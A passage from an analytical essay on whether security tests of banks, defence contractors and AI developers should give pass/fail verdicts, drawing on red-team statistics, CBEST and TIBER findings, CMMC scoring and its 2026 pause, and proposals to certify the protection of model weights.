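Suppose a real attacker has a 10% chance of getting into the first imaginary bank with forged emails, and an 80% chance of reaching the payment system from there. The whole attack then succeeds 8% of the time. The red team got in with a leg-up, so its success is evidence only about the second step. The authority would treat a difficult attack as easy if it counted the flag as lost, but it would overlook a serious weakness behind the outer defences if it ignored the flag.

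That bank would fail if the authority required that testers reach no flag, and pass if it required only that they reach none without help. The second rule would pass a bank where any employee's account leads to the payment server. It would also count the online banking servers in the bank's favour, although the testers ran out of time there.

### What three failed attacks can show

In a simpler case, the testers get no leg-ups and fail to reach any flag in three scenarios. How confident can the bank be that a fourth attack would fail too?

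If each attack has the same chance of success, p, and the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all three fail is (1 − p)³. If p were 63%, each attack would fail 37% of the time, and all three would fail about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With any higher p, three failures would be rarer, so statisticians call 63% the 95% upper bound on p.

The true chance may be much lower. But three failures on their own can't rule out a chance of, say, 60%, and nobody would call a bank secure if the next attack had a 60% chance of success. After n failures in a row, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which falls slowly:

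| Attacks in a row that failed | 95% upper bound on the chance that the next one succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

At three attacks per test, a bank would need 20 tests to complete 59 attacks. With one test every three years, the last would start 57 years after the first. By then the bank would have replaced its computers many times, so the early results would be no evidence about the systems it was then using.

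Real scenarios don't meet the assumptions behind these figures, partly because they often overlap. If several scenarios begin with a forged email, GFMA says, the testers only need to try it once. The Bank of England likewise lets testers combine the steps that scenarios share and then branch out. If three scenarios depend on the same email and nobody falls for it, the bank has in effect survived one attack, and the bound goes back up to 95%. Even scenarios with no steps in common usually share the testers, their tools and the defenders on duty.

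The attacks also differ in difficulty, since a bank may be good at keeping its services running but bad at keeping its data confidential. A real attacker can choose the easiest route. The Bank of England notes that attackers skip steps, repeat them and adapt their tactics to circumstances. The next attack therefore won't be a random draw from the same set as the last three.

Some of the calculation's assumptions are too harsh on the bank. The intelligence provider builds its scenarios around the most serious threats it has identified, so three failed attacks may be better evidence of security than three failed attacks chosen at random. The calculation also leaves out everything else known about the bank. An auditor who has checked its encryption and access rights could reasonably put the chance of a successful attack far below 63%. But a pass on that basis would rest mostly on the auditor's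 work and only slightly on the failed attacks.

### Why a fail is easier to justify than a pass

If the red team gets from the internet into the payment system without help, it has shown that a route exists. Even 59 failed attempts would not show that there is no route, because the testers cannot list every possible route, let alone try them all.

When a test attack succeeds, a fail verdict shows that the defences have a hole, but not how often attackers would find it. If one of three independent, equally hard attacks succeeds, the 95% lower bound on each attack's chance of success is only 1.7%.

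The argument about evidence therefore rules out only a pass. An authority could announce before the test that a bank fails if testers imitating a criminal gang create an unauthorised transfer without a leg-up. If the logs showed that the testers had done this, the authority could declare a fail without overstating the evidence. If the testers hadn't done it, the bank would get no verdict. The first imaginary bank would get none, because its testers needed an employee's account as a leg-up.

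One objection is that people would soon treat "not failed" as "passed". If customers could look up which banks had failed, they would assume the others were safe, and the authority would in effect be giving the passes it had refused to give. This problem is serious if the verdict is published, but less so if it is confidential, since a supervisor who also has the findings can see how little a failed attack proves.

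Another objection to pass-fail verdicts is that banks would be more tempted to hire a lenient red team if they faced consequences only when the red team succeeded. Minimum qualifications for testers help, but they don't remove the incentive. An authority that issued fail verdicts would have a good reason to choose the testers itself.

A fail can also be out of date when it arrives. The first imaginary bank changed its exposed password in April, two days after the attack ended, but an authority would not have finished reading the reports and issued a fail until the autumn. The fail would still be fair if it concerned the root cause, because other files might also contain exposed passwords, but the testers proved only the one case.

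None of this makes a fail verdict unsound. An authority that wants to withhold fail verdicts as well as passes needs a different argument. It could argue that grades make banks less candid, or that a fail adds nothing to the finding unless it leads to some restriction.

### Testing model weights against a state

A pass and a fail differ much more in their strength as evidence when the attacker is a state. The attacker in the draft SL5 standard has vastly more people and time than a minimal red team under DORA. If the red team managed to copy a developer's weights, the state almost certainly could too, but the red team's failure would be almost no evidence that the state would fail. Giving the red team a leg-up would not weaken the conclusion from a success much, provided a state could get the same help by recruiting an employee.

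A failed attack is better evidence at the bottom of RAND's scale. If an elite team spends three months attacking a developer's systems and fails, a hobbyist would probably fail too, and an authority could say with some confidence that the developer can stop amateurs. But there are many more amateurs than elite teams, and one of them may get lucky. If 100 amateurs each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

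Repeated attempts matter especially for model weights, because even a single theft cannot be undone. For a bank, a 5% chance of success per attack might look like a reasonable target. At that rate, 20 independent attempts on a developer would give a 64% chance of at least one theft. To keep the total risk over 20 attempts below 5%, the chance per attempt would have to be about 0.26%. Under the same generous assumptions as before, establishing a rate that low would take 1,169 failed attacks in a row.

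No authority will run 1,169 attacks, so a pass at SL4 or SL5 would have to rest mainly on how the developer has built its systems. Some claims about design can be checked directly. Suppose the only link out of a secure network can physically carry no more than 100 megabytes a day. An engineer can measure that limit, and it applies to every attacker who uses the link, however skilled. Sending a terabyte would take about 27 years. A pass on this one property would be well founded, but it wouldn't cover a second link that nobody knows about or an employee who walks out with a hard drive.

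The comparability objection, however, is weaker for AI developers than for banks. Banks run different services and attract different attackers, so each gets its own scenarios. Developers of leading models all have weights to protect, and the security levels define the attacker the same way for all of them. An authority could set every developer the same flag, such as copying a harmless file of the same size from where the weights are stored, and give every red team the same starting account. The developers' systems would still differ, but the authority would have a better basis for comparing developers than a bank supervisor has for comparing banks.

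### How fast a result ages

The ECB gives three years as the normal interval between tests because of the money and resources a test takes. It doesn't claim that a result stays valid that long. GFMA wants the financial sector to review its threat scenarios more often than every three years because threats change quickly. So even in banking, the threat scenarios behind a test can be out of date before the next one.

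Once testers have found an attack route, it stays open until somebody closes it, and it only gets easier to use as attackers improve. A failed attack becomes weaker evidence of security whenever the defenders change their systems or attackers get better, so a pass would become outdated even if the developer had changed nothing since the test.

AI speeds this up to the extent that it does an attacker's work. The Bank of England already lists AI-driven automation among the techniques of highly capable attackers, alongside custom malware and exploits for unknown flaws. If AI doubled testers' output every year, three testers could do as much in a 12-week test three years from now as 24 can today. If output doubled every six months, they could match 192. Both rates are assumptions, and extra work doesn't turn into successful attacks at a fixed rate. But an authority that issued a three-year pass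 would be assuming a slow rate without having measured it.

The results of some failed attacks go out of date faster than others, as the first imaginary bank's test shows. The testers ran out of time before they gained control of the online banking servers, so a faster attacker might succeed next year. Their forged emails fooled nobody, but an AI system could write better ones that do. The customer database, however, opens only for someone who plugs in a physical key. More computing power doesn't produce the key, although it may help an attacker find a way around it.

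The red team would have to record why each attack failed and which AI systems the team used for a result on weight security to be useful a year later. Whenever a much more capable AI system appears, the authority could then have testers repeat the steps that failed for lack of time or skill, without waiting for the next full test. If a step that failed in January succeeds in June, the developer has a new weakness to repair even though its own systems have not changed. If the step fails again, the authority has learned only that the defences against it still stop the attackers and tools available in June.

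## The case for binary certification

An authority that cannot run enough attacks to justify a pass can instead base its verdict on whether the organisation has specified defences. In most certification schemes, an assessor checks whether each defence on a fixed list is in place. The result doesn't depend on which routes a red team happened to try, so the statistics of failed attacks don't apply to it. However, it shows only whether the organisation meets the standard, not whether an attacker could get in.

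### Decisions that need a yes or no

A defence ministry that wants an engineering workshop to make a missile part can either send it the drawings or withhold them, with little in between. Likewise, a licensing body grants or refuses a licence, and a minister lets a project go ahead or stops it. An insurer has more options because it can charge a risky customer more, but it still has to decide whether to offer a policy.

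Anyone who receives a long report on the workshop's weaknesses must therefore turn it into a yes-or-no decision. If the authority that examined the workshop won't do this, every buyer must do it alone, with less information and probably less expertise.

The buyer often never sees the report. The imaginary bank keeps its findings confidential because they would help a criminal, and its attestation omits how well the defences held. A firm can show a certificate to anyone without revealing a route into its network. Publishing a refusal would point criminals to a weak target, but a scheme can instead list only the firms that passed, although a firm's absence from the list would still hint at weakness.

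A fixed standard also treats firms alike. Under CBEST, each bank discusses its remediation plan with its regulator, so two banks with the same weakness could end up with different deadlines. If the standard is published, both banks know in advance what they must do, and either can object if an assessor demands more.

Finally, refusing a certificate penalizes the firm immediately. A workshop that needs a certificate to win a contract loses the contract on the day the assessor refuses. The imaginary bank, by contrast, gave itself until March 2028, a year after the attack, to move its passwords to an encrypted store, and it kept all its customers in the meantime.

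### CMMC and its three levels

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, built a scheme of this kind, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), for its suppliers. Many of them keep sensitive military information on their own computers. The scheme's rules are in the US government's online code of regulations (eCFR, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program*, 2024).

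Contractors already had to protect this information before CMMC, but they assessed their own compliance. According to The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit organisation that accredits CMMC's assessment firms, many fell short of the requirements and misreported their progress. The department introduced CMMC in 2020 and reduced its five levels to three in 2021, according to *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, from the news site MeriTalk.

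| Level | What the contractor holds | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information: non-public information about a government contract | 15 | The contractor |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information: sensitive material below the level of official secrets, such as technical drawings | 110 | The contractor or an outside assessment firm, depending on the contract |
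| 3 | Some of the same material, where the department wants more protection | 24 on top of Level 2 | Government assessors |

The 110 requirements of Level 2 come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cover who may log in, how the firm trains and screens its staff, what it records about activity on its network, who can enter its buildings and how it responds to incidents. NIST divides them into 320 smaller objectives. A requirement counts as met only if the firm's evidence satisfies every objective that applies, and drafts don't count as evidence.

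An outside assessment needs at least two certified assessors. The lead assessor must have five years' experience in cybersecurity and three in assessment or audit. The assessors check whether the defences exist, work as intended and have the desired effect, but they don't have to break in.

### How 110 answers become one verdict

Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the workshop starts with 110 points. For each unmet requirement, it loses five points if the gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of the protected information, three if the effect would be specific and confined, and one if it would be limited or indirect. Because 42 of the requirements carry five points each, the deductions can bring a firm's score down to −203.

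Two requirements allow partial credit. A firm that requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, only when administrators and remote users log in loses three points instead of five. The same goes for a firm that encrypts its data with software the government hasn't validated. Assessors can't complete the assessment if a firm has no up-to-date system security plan, which describes its systems and how it protects them.

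Final status requires a firm to meet all 110 requirements. A firm that falls short can get conditional status if it scores at least 88 points, 80% of the maximum. Each unmet requirement must also be worth only one point, with an exception for unvalidated encryption. A few one-point requirements, such as escorting visitors, must be met even for conditional status.

| What the assessors find | Score | Result |
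|---|---|---|
| Everything in place | 110 | Final status |
| One five-point gap | 105 | No status |
| 22 one-point gaps of the permitted kind | 88 | Conditional status |
| 23 one-point gaps | 87 | No status |

A firm with 105 points can therefore fail while a firm with 88 gets a contract. This odd result is deliberate, or at least sensible, because it stops a firm from making up for one serious gap with many minor precautions. CMMC's rule shows that a scheme can have a total and still treat some gaps as disqualifying, which addresses a frequent complaint from people who dislike grades, that a total hides what matters.

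The imaginary bank's worst finding would have violated NIST's requirement 3.5.10, a five-point requirement under which firms must store passwords only in cryptographically protected form. If the workshop kept an administrator's password in a readable file on a shared drive, its score would drop to 105 and it would get no status until it fixed the problem. It could ask the assessors to look again within ten business days of the assessment, provided they hadn't yet delivered their report.

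But the assessors would have to know about the file. They would probably read the workshop's password policy, question its engineers and test some systems, and they could easily miss a stray text file. A red team would be more likely to find it because it searches shared drives for files like it.

### The 180 days

A firm with conditional status has a plan that lists its open gaps, much like a bank's remediation plan, but it doesn't choose the deadline. It has 180 days to close every gap and have an assessment firm confirm this. The Federal Register (2025) notice of the department's purchasing rule repeats the limit. Contracting officers can award the firm a contract during that period.

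If the workshop misses the deadline, its status expires under the closeout rule, even if it was nearly done. The department can then use its ordinary remedies under the contract, and the workshop can't win further contracts at that level for the system concerned until it earns a new status.

A Level 2 certificate lasts three years, counted from the date of conditional certification if there was one, and a senior manager must confirm every year that the firm still complies. Government assessors can also recheck the firm, and if they find that its defences have weakened, their result overrides the certificate.

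The workshop also receives a findings report giving the assessors' reasons for each objective it failed. CMMC therefore provides a verdict, findings and a repair plan together, which somewhat weakens the idea that an authority has to choose between grading firms and helping them learn.

Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for cloud services, a government official weighs an outside assessor's evidence and decides whether to accept the risk of using the service, whereas CMMC's verdict follows from the score. The provider then has to keep supplying evidence. If a contractor under CMMC keeps controlled information in the cloud, the service must have FedRAMP authorisation at the "Moderate" level or offer equivalent security. A yes-or-no rule doesn't settle what it covers, and the Cyber AB complains that contractors struggle to work out whether a supplier counts as a cloud provider and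 whether its security is equivalent.

### A roll-out that stopped before the outside checks

The department planned four phases. From 10 November 2025, contractors had to assess themselves at Level 1 or 2. A year later, applicable contracts would start to require Level 2 certificates from outside assessors. Level 3 would follow in 2027 and full coverage in 2028.

The department suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026, before it could begin, and announced a review but kept the self-assessments, according to the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments from existing contracts and open tenders. The review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), but the pause was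 still in place when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee on 18 November.

Cost was the main reason for the pause. The department cited US Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for a small business that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that may assess itself (MeriTalk, *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). One witness at the November hearing, whose company has five people, was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, assessment and repairs (MeriTalk, *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*). Some suppliers told Reuters that the expense and the wait for assessors were making them reconsider defence work altogether (CNA, *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*).

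These figures are weaker evidence against certification than they look. If the two official estimates describe similar firms, about two thirds of the cost remains without any outside check. Most of the money would then go on meeting the standard and documenting it, which contractors still have to do. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review* explains that the suspension changes how and when outsiders verify the defences, but contractors are still legally required to have them.

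The shortage of assessors is a more serious problem. Roughly 80,000 firms were expected to need an outside assessment, according to *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Poireault, 2026). The Cyber AB counts about 2,000 Level 2 certificates issued since early 2025, over 110 assessment firms and over 1,100 certified assessors. If those assessors worked in pairs and every firm renewed after three years, each pair would need to complete about 48 assessments a year, nearly one a week. The Cyber AB expected to have enough people by the end of 2028, which would have been a long wait for a workshop that needed a certificate to get its next contract.

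### What a certificate can miss

The US retailer Target was certified under the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013, its chief executive said afterwards. Between late November and mid-December, criminals stole about 40 million card numbers from the company. The breach shows how little a customer could infer from a certificate only two months old. One breach doesn't show that certified firms are no safer than others, since nobody claims that a certificate stops every attack.

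Some defences built for certification exist mainly on paper. The best evidence of this for CMMC comes from The Cyber AB, which has a strong interest in defending the scheme and had to pass a government assessment against the Level 2 requirements itself. It says it wrote risk assessments to match the wording of the standard and the keywords assessors look for, and ran exercises only because the assessment required them. It thinks much of this paperwork was out of proportion to its effect on security. It found multi-factor authentication, tight limits on access, monitoring and prompt software updates most useful.

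The rules can also let weaknesses through. Assessors count a requirement as met despite a temporary weakness if the firm has a proper plan to fix it and is making progress. They also rely mostly on documents to assess computers that could hold controlled information but aren't supposed to, even though these may be on the same network as the protected ones. If the firm's paperwork raises doubts, assessors can make a limited check, as long as it doesn't add much to the time or cost. That limit doesn't apply to an intruder or a red team that starts on one of these computers.

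Contractors choose and pay their assessment firm, so a firm known for strictness could lose business to a lenient one. The rules bar assessors from assessing a company that they helped to prepare within the previous three years, and the threat of a government re-check gives them a reason to be careful, but the contractor still pays the assessor. Banks hire their own red teams too, but those tests don't produce a pass that a lenient team could give.

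A fixed list also goes out of date. NIST has published a third revision of its list, but CMMC assessors work from the second, from February 2020, because the regulation names that edition. Updating the requirements means changing the regulation, and the department took years to finalize the first version.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said of the scheme in September 2026, "Compliance doesn't equal security", and called it a check at one point in time. That is true, but the department largely replaced outside assessments with self-assessments against the same 110 requirements, and those also measure compliance at one point in time.

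### What happens when nobody checks

Defenders of certification have a good answer to most of these complaints, which is that the alternative, self-assessment, has weaknesses of its own. The Cyber AB found that even its own self-assessments were less rigorous than the outside assessments that followed. It attributes this to a conflict of interest, since the people who report gaps to management are also responsible for preventing them.

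A case from November 2026 suggests how far this can go. The defence contractor ILC Dover and an affiliate paid $13 million to settle claims that they had taken government money while knowingly breaking the security terms of their contracts. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists allegations that include missing system security plans during much of 2018 to 2024, defences the companies never fully put in place, and inaccurate assessments. The government did not allege that anyone had stolen data. The case followed a whistleblower's lawsuit, according to the law firm Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026).

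The companies settled, so these remain allegations. But a missing security plan is the first thing a CMMC assessor would notice, because the assessment can't go ahead without one. If the allegations are true, even a mediocre outside check could have exposed the problem within days, instead of the years it apparently took.

Buyers also seem to want the certificate for their own purposes. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, in which 78.2% of responding contractors already had a Level 2 certificate or were still working towards certification, although many of them must have known of the pause. Only 23.3% of the prime contractors, which deal directly with the department, were relaxing their requirements for their own suppliers. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, so its respondents may be keener on certification than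 most contractors.

Even Redspin wants changes. *Reforming CMMC RFI*, its response to the review, proposes that firms show that their defences work instead of producing paperwork about them. Outside assessors would still check contractors holding the information whose loss would do the most damage, while other contractors would go back to assessing themselves under stricter rules. By official estimates, this would save those other contractors only about a third of the cost, but it would keep the verdict where a wrong one would do the most harm.

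### When a model's abilities set the bar

Model weights would be in that group on almost any view of the danger. CMMC is in one respect a closer precedent for them than bank tests, because it protects information from theft, and stolen missile drawings are as hard to get back as stolen weights.

AI developers have also set themselves a yes-or-no question. Several have published safety frameworks that require a certain standard of security once a model reaches a certain level of ability, for instance in helping people make biological weapons. The developer either meets that standard or doesn't, and its framework may require it to hold back the model until it does.

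Suppose a developer's new model crosses its threshold in March, and a red team then reports 12 weaknesses in the systems that store the weights. Engineers can use the report to see what to repair, but the company's directors can't use it to determine whether they may release the model in April unless somebody has decided which of the 12 are serious enough to stop them. The developer would be making that decision with a launch date approaching, whereas the US Department of Defense made it for CMMC before any assessor arrived.

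So far, developers have mostly judged for themselves whether they meet a security standard. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated its "ASL-3" protections, including a stricter security standard for weights, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic both wrote the standard and judged that it was in force. A defence contractor that assesses itself also judges its own compliance, but it can't write the 110 requirements.

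The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes part of this a public commitment. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter define a security goal, naming the attackers their defences should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups, and taking account of what their models can do. But each developer defines its own goal, so there isn't yet a common standard that a buyer could use to compare two developers, as a contracting officer can compare two CMMC statuses.

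### Proposals to certify developers

The most direct proposal from RAND researchers is a voluntary certification scheme run by an industry consortium, described in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). A developer would register its model, assess itself, and then submit to an audit by an outside firm. A committee would review the result, and the developer would appear in a public register if it passed. Monitoring would continue afterwards, and the consortium could demand repairs, suspend or withdraw the certificate, and publish the names of developers who broke the rules.

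The researchers rate the likely level of security under a consortium of developers as medium to low, because a consortium that needs members has a reason to set an easy standard, and because developers would have little reason besides their reputation to join. But they think developers might take rules more seriously if they had helped to write them, and that those rules would fit how the companies work.

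Under another of their options, which resembles FedRAMP, the government would authorise developers whose models its agencies want to use. An outside assessor would check the developer against one of three tiers, and the government could suspend or revoke the authorisation. A developer could still decline federal business, which limits how much the government can demand. They also describe a mandatory regime that Congress would set up.

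Some of CMMC's problems would matter less for AI developers. Only a few developers of leading models would need certificates, compared with 80,000 suppliers under CMMC, so a small number of assessors could cope. The $593,800 that troubled small workshops is less than 1% of RAND's figure of $78 million for training GPT-4, though checking defences against a state would cost a good deal more than a CMMC assessment. Model weights are also easier to identify than controlled information. Small contractors told Congress that officials mark controlled information so inconsistently that firms end up securing far more than they need to. AI developers know which files contain the weights, although finding every laptop and server with a copy may take some work.

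Having the assessed company pay its assessor is the exception, because it becomes a bigger problem in a small market. CMMC's assessment firms have issued about 18 certificates each on average, so they can risk losing a client. If only five developers needed certificates, an assessor that refused one of them would risk losing a fifth of the market. An authority could avoid this by choosing the assessor itself and recovering the fee from the developer.

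The conditional status would need care too. The department lets a firm hold sensitive drawings for 180 days while its defences have known gaps, because it has ruled out the serious gaps in advance. An authority for AI could do the same, but somebody would first have to decide which measures for protecting weights can wait. RAND's security levels set out minimum measures for each level but include no points scale for ranking them. Experts could probably agree on a scale for defences against criminals, but would find it harder to agree on one for defences against states, whose abilities they already dispute.

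A refusal is supposed to hurt the firm, but it also hurts a buyer that needs what the firm makes. In CMMC's second phase, the department faced the loss of some small suppliers among tens of thousands, and it withdrew the requirement four months before it was due to take effect. A government that depended on two or three AI developers would find it much harder to refuse one of them.

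## Whether organisations repair more when they are not graded

A threat-led test improves security only if the testers find weaknesses and the tested firm then repairs them. People who oppose grades worry mainly that grading makes weaknesses harder to find, because they expect that a bank that could fail the test would keep its worst systems out of scope, warn its defenders and press the testers to soften their report. Supporters of grades are mainly concerned about repairs, and expect a bank that faces no penalty to ignore the findings.

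Both sides could be right, because the number of repairs is the number of weaknesses found multiplied by the share repaired. Suppose an ungraded test of the imaginary bank finds 24 weaknesses and the bank repairs half of them, or 12. If the test is graded, the bank steers the testers away from its oldest systems, so they find only 15 weaknesses, but it repairs 90% of those, or 13 to 14. In this case, grading leads to slightly more repairs. But if the bank already repaired 80% of its findings without a grade, it would complete about 19 repairs, and grading would reduce that number.

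These numbers are invented, and they don't account for differences between weaknesses. A bank that hides something would probably hide its worst system, and a bank that repairs only some of its findings may start with those that are cheapest to fix. But the numbers show that one would need to know how much a grade makes firms hide and how much firms repair without one.

### Who pays the testers, and how a bank could look better

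Banks in both Britain and the EU normally hire and pay their own testers. In CBEST, a bank invites bids, interviews candidates and picks from a register of accredited companies, which gives those companies some reason to be easy to work with.

CBEST has no grade, yet the Bank of England tells testers to alert the regulator if they suspect a firm has manipulated the process "to show a more positive result". Its examples are leaving vulnerable or important systems out of scope, telling system owners or the security team about the test, altering final reports, and putting undue pressure on testers. Opponents of grades expect grading to cause much the same behaviour.

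The Bank of England gives no number of cases, so the warning doesn't show that such manipulation is common. But it suggests that removing the grade doesn't remove the temptation. A bank still has reasons to look good, because the regulator uses the results to form a view of the bank's security, repairs cost money, and an executive has to answer for the remediation plan.

The Bank of England has a safeguard against each trick:

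- The regulator itself identifies the business services that the test must cover. The bank proposes the systems behind them and has to justify its choice.
- The regulator must approve every new member of the control group, and the bank must report any suspected leak immediately.
- The regulator's standard contract clauses let it request every draft of the testers' reports, so it could compare a harsh first version with a mild final one.
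- The testers have to report undue pressure themselves.

The last of these looks the weakest. A testing company that reports a bank will probably lose that client and may worry about losing others. It could lose its accreditation for staying silent, but only if somebody finds out.

A bank might also want to fix a vulnerability quietly before the simulated attack begins. Under CBEST, if the threat intelligence provider discovers a major vulnerability, the control group may fix it at once but should tell the regulator. The testers can then proceed as if it were still open, so the bank becomes safer and the test keeps the finding. An authority that issued grades would have to decide whether to count the fixed vulnerability against the bank, and a bank that expected it to count would be less willing to report it.

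The Bank of England now strongly encourages firms to use a different provider for each CBEST test, and regulators will ask for an explanation when a firm doesn't. The Bank's stated reasons are that different testers bring different methods and that the sector shouldn't depend too heavily on one company. Rotation might also make testers more independent, since a company that doesn't expect a bank to hire it again has less to gain from pleasing that bank, though it would still want a good reputation with other banks.

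None of this shows how much worse the problem would be with a grade. The US defence contractors who misreported their own compliance before CMMC had contracts at stake, which fits the view that higher stakes make people less honest. But those contractors assessed themselves, whereas a bank that wants to mislead a regulator has to get past an outside team first.

### Whether a bank can trust the separation from supervision

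A bank will be more candid during a test if the person overseeing the test doesn't also decide how strictly to supervise the bank. The European Commission encourages authorities to separate these jobs, TIBER-EU lets them exclude supervisors from the test, and the ECB has a separate testing team.

This gives the imaginary bank some protection. While agreeing the scope, its control team can tell the test manager that an old payment server is in poor condition and would make a good target. If the same official also supervised the bank, the control team might not mention it.

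This protection is limited because the Commission's advice is not a ban and covers only the period of the test. The supervisors receive the summary and the remediation plan afterwards. The ECB's regular reviews of large banks produce scores and a capital requirement, so findings from an ungraded test could still influence a bank's scores.

A cautious bank should therefore assume that its supervisors will eventually learn about every important weakness. It can trust that they will learn later, with fuller context and a test manager on hand to explain what a captured flag means, but it can't expect them to ignore what they learn. An authority that promised to keep the findings from supervisors would probably get more candour, but nobody could then insist on the repairs.

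British banks get even less separation. As a minimum criterion of CBEST, the Bank of England requires that supervisors can oversee outcomes and repairs at every stage from planning to review. The regulator also expects to be told immediately about any issue that matters to its other work, and may act on that information. The Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021), a letter to the senior managers responsible for cyber security, describes the agreed remediation plans as the main focus for dealing with the tested firms' weaknesses.

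In Britain, then, trust has to come from how supervisors behave. If a bank admits that one of its systems is weak and gets a demanding but realistic deadline, it will probably be open next time. If the admission leads to a sanction, other banks will hear about it and may be less open themselves.

Comparing Britain with the EU could in principle test whether separation makes banks more candid. If it does, banks tested under TIBER-EU should propose testing riskier systems than similar banks do under CBEST. But the authorities would have to publish how firms chose their scopes, and they have good reasons to keep that confidential.

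### What CBEST finds from year to year

The UK regulators' thematic reports are the best public record of what happens under a findings-based scheme, but they contain limited numerical data. The 2021 letter covers over 400 findings from 20 firms, and the Bank of England's *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023) covers over 350 from 14.

| Edition | Firms or tests | What the regulators counted | Average |
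|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 firms | Over 400 findings | About 20 per firm |
| 2022 | 14 firms | Over 350 findings | About 25 per firm |
| 2023 | Not given | No total | |
| 2024 | Not given | No total | |
| 2025 | 13 tests | 469 successful tactics | About 36 per test |

The last column doesn't show that security declined, because it covers tactics rather than findings, and testers might use several tactics to exploit one weakness. Even the rise from 20 to 25 findings per firm may mean only that the regulators tested different firms, or that some testers split one problem into three entries.

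The weaknesses themselves are easier to compare, at least from 2023, when the regulators first published the report in full, according to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The table draws on the Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) and the next two editions.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed passwords | Firms failed to search internal stores for them | Unprotected on internal file shares | In spreadsheets and open file shares |
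| Too few barriers inside the network | Poorly separated corporate networks | "Flat" networks; development systems not separated from live ones | Critical systems not separated from each other |
| Poor monitoring | Missing logs, or logs kept too briefly | Badly tuned detection; data theft missed | Badly tuned detection; data theft missed |
| Too much public information | Technical details in job descriptions and on social media | Sensitive data in job descriptions | Sensitive information in job descriptions or on social media |

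The imaginary bank's password on a shared drive would have fitted in any of these reports. In 2023, the Bank of England called weaknesses in corporate networks "a recurring issue", and in 2024 it wrote that the findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences.

The table is not evidence that banks fail to repair what testers find, because the regulators don't name the firms and each report may cover different ones. If CBEST covered 39 firms and tested a different 13 each year, no firm would appear twice in the three reports. The table would then look the same even if every firm had repaired every weakness within a month.

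Repeated mistakes across different firms are better evidence about the published lessons than about the repairs. By 2025, any British bank could have read two years of public warnings about passwords in shared files. Some probably searched their drives as a result. But a large firm has thousands of employees who can create such files, and a red team needs to find only one file.

Firms propose their own scores for threat intelligence, and their providers review them. These scores changed a lot between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 and 2024, they were lowest for planning and for the daily work of producing intelligence. In 2025, according to the Bank of England, the daily work was the strongest area for most firms, and scores in all areas were above target.

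Firms may have improved, the 2025 group may have been better from the start, or firms may have scored themselves more generously. The Bank of England describes the 2025 scores as self-assessed and doesn't explain how far the providers corrected them. This is a concern for anyone who wants to grade firms on questionnaire answers, because a high score makes a bank look good. A bank gains much less from persuading its testers to combine 25 findings into 20.

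Regulators have presumably also seen banks complete every task in a repair plan and become hardly any safer, judging by the Bank of England's advice in 2025. Besides its warning about quick fixes, the Bank advised firms to decide early how they will measure whether a finding is closed. It wants them to set milestones for reducing risk as well as for completing technical tasks, and to have risk managers and internal auditors check the work.

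None of the reports gives the share of weaknesses that firms repaired, or repaired on time. The regulators should be able to work it out, because each firm officially confirms when it has completed a remedial measure. No authority seems to have published a repair rate for a national TIBER programme either, or an evaluation comparing tested banks with similar untested ones. Another very useful figure would be how often testers returning to a bank can still use a weakness from the previous test. An authority could publish that as a single percentage without naming anyone.

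### Findings that nobody had to act on

The US military is a less favourable example of findings-based testing, and there auditors did look at the repairs. In 2018, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the security of weapon systems that the Defense Department was developing. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* reports that between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found weaknesses that threatened the mission of nearly every system they tested. They often used simple methods, and one team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

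In one test, the programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but nobody had put it in place, which they blamed on a contractor's error. In another test, the team exploited ten vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

The figure of 1 in 20 is accurate, but it comes from a single test report that GAO picked as an example. GAO gives no average, so the figure isn't a repair rate for the department. Some delays also have good reasons. Officials in one programme said they were supposed to install software updates within 21 days of release, but fully testing an update on a weapon could take months. Some deployed systems can receive updates only at particular locations.

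The military's testers were mostly government teams, so they had no client to please. This made them more independent than a red team hired by a bank, but their independence did not get the weaknesses repaired.

GAO also found the kind of resistance that opponents of grades would expect. Until about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid cybersecurity assessments. Their systems had no cybersecurity requirements, so they thought the systems shouldn't be evaluated. After a test, some officials dismissed the results as unrealistic because the testers had received more information and access than an attacker would have. The results could inform the decision to put a weapon into service, so the tests had some consequences. But officials seem to have been defensive about findings even without a formal fail.

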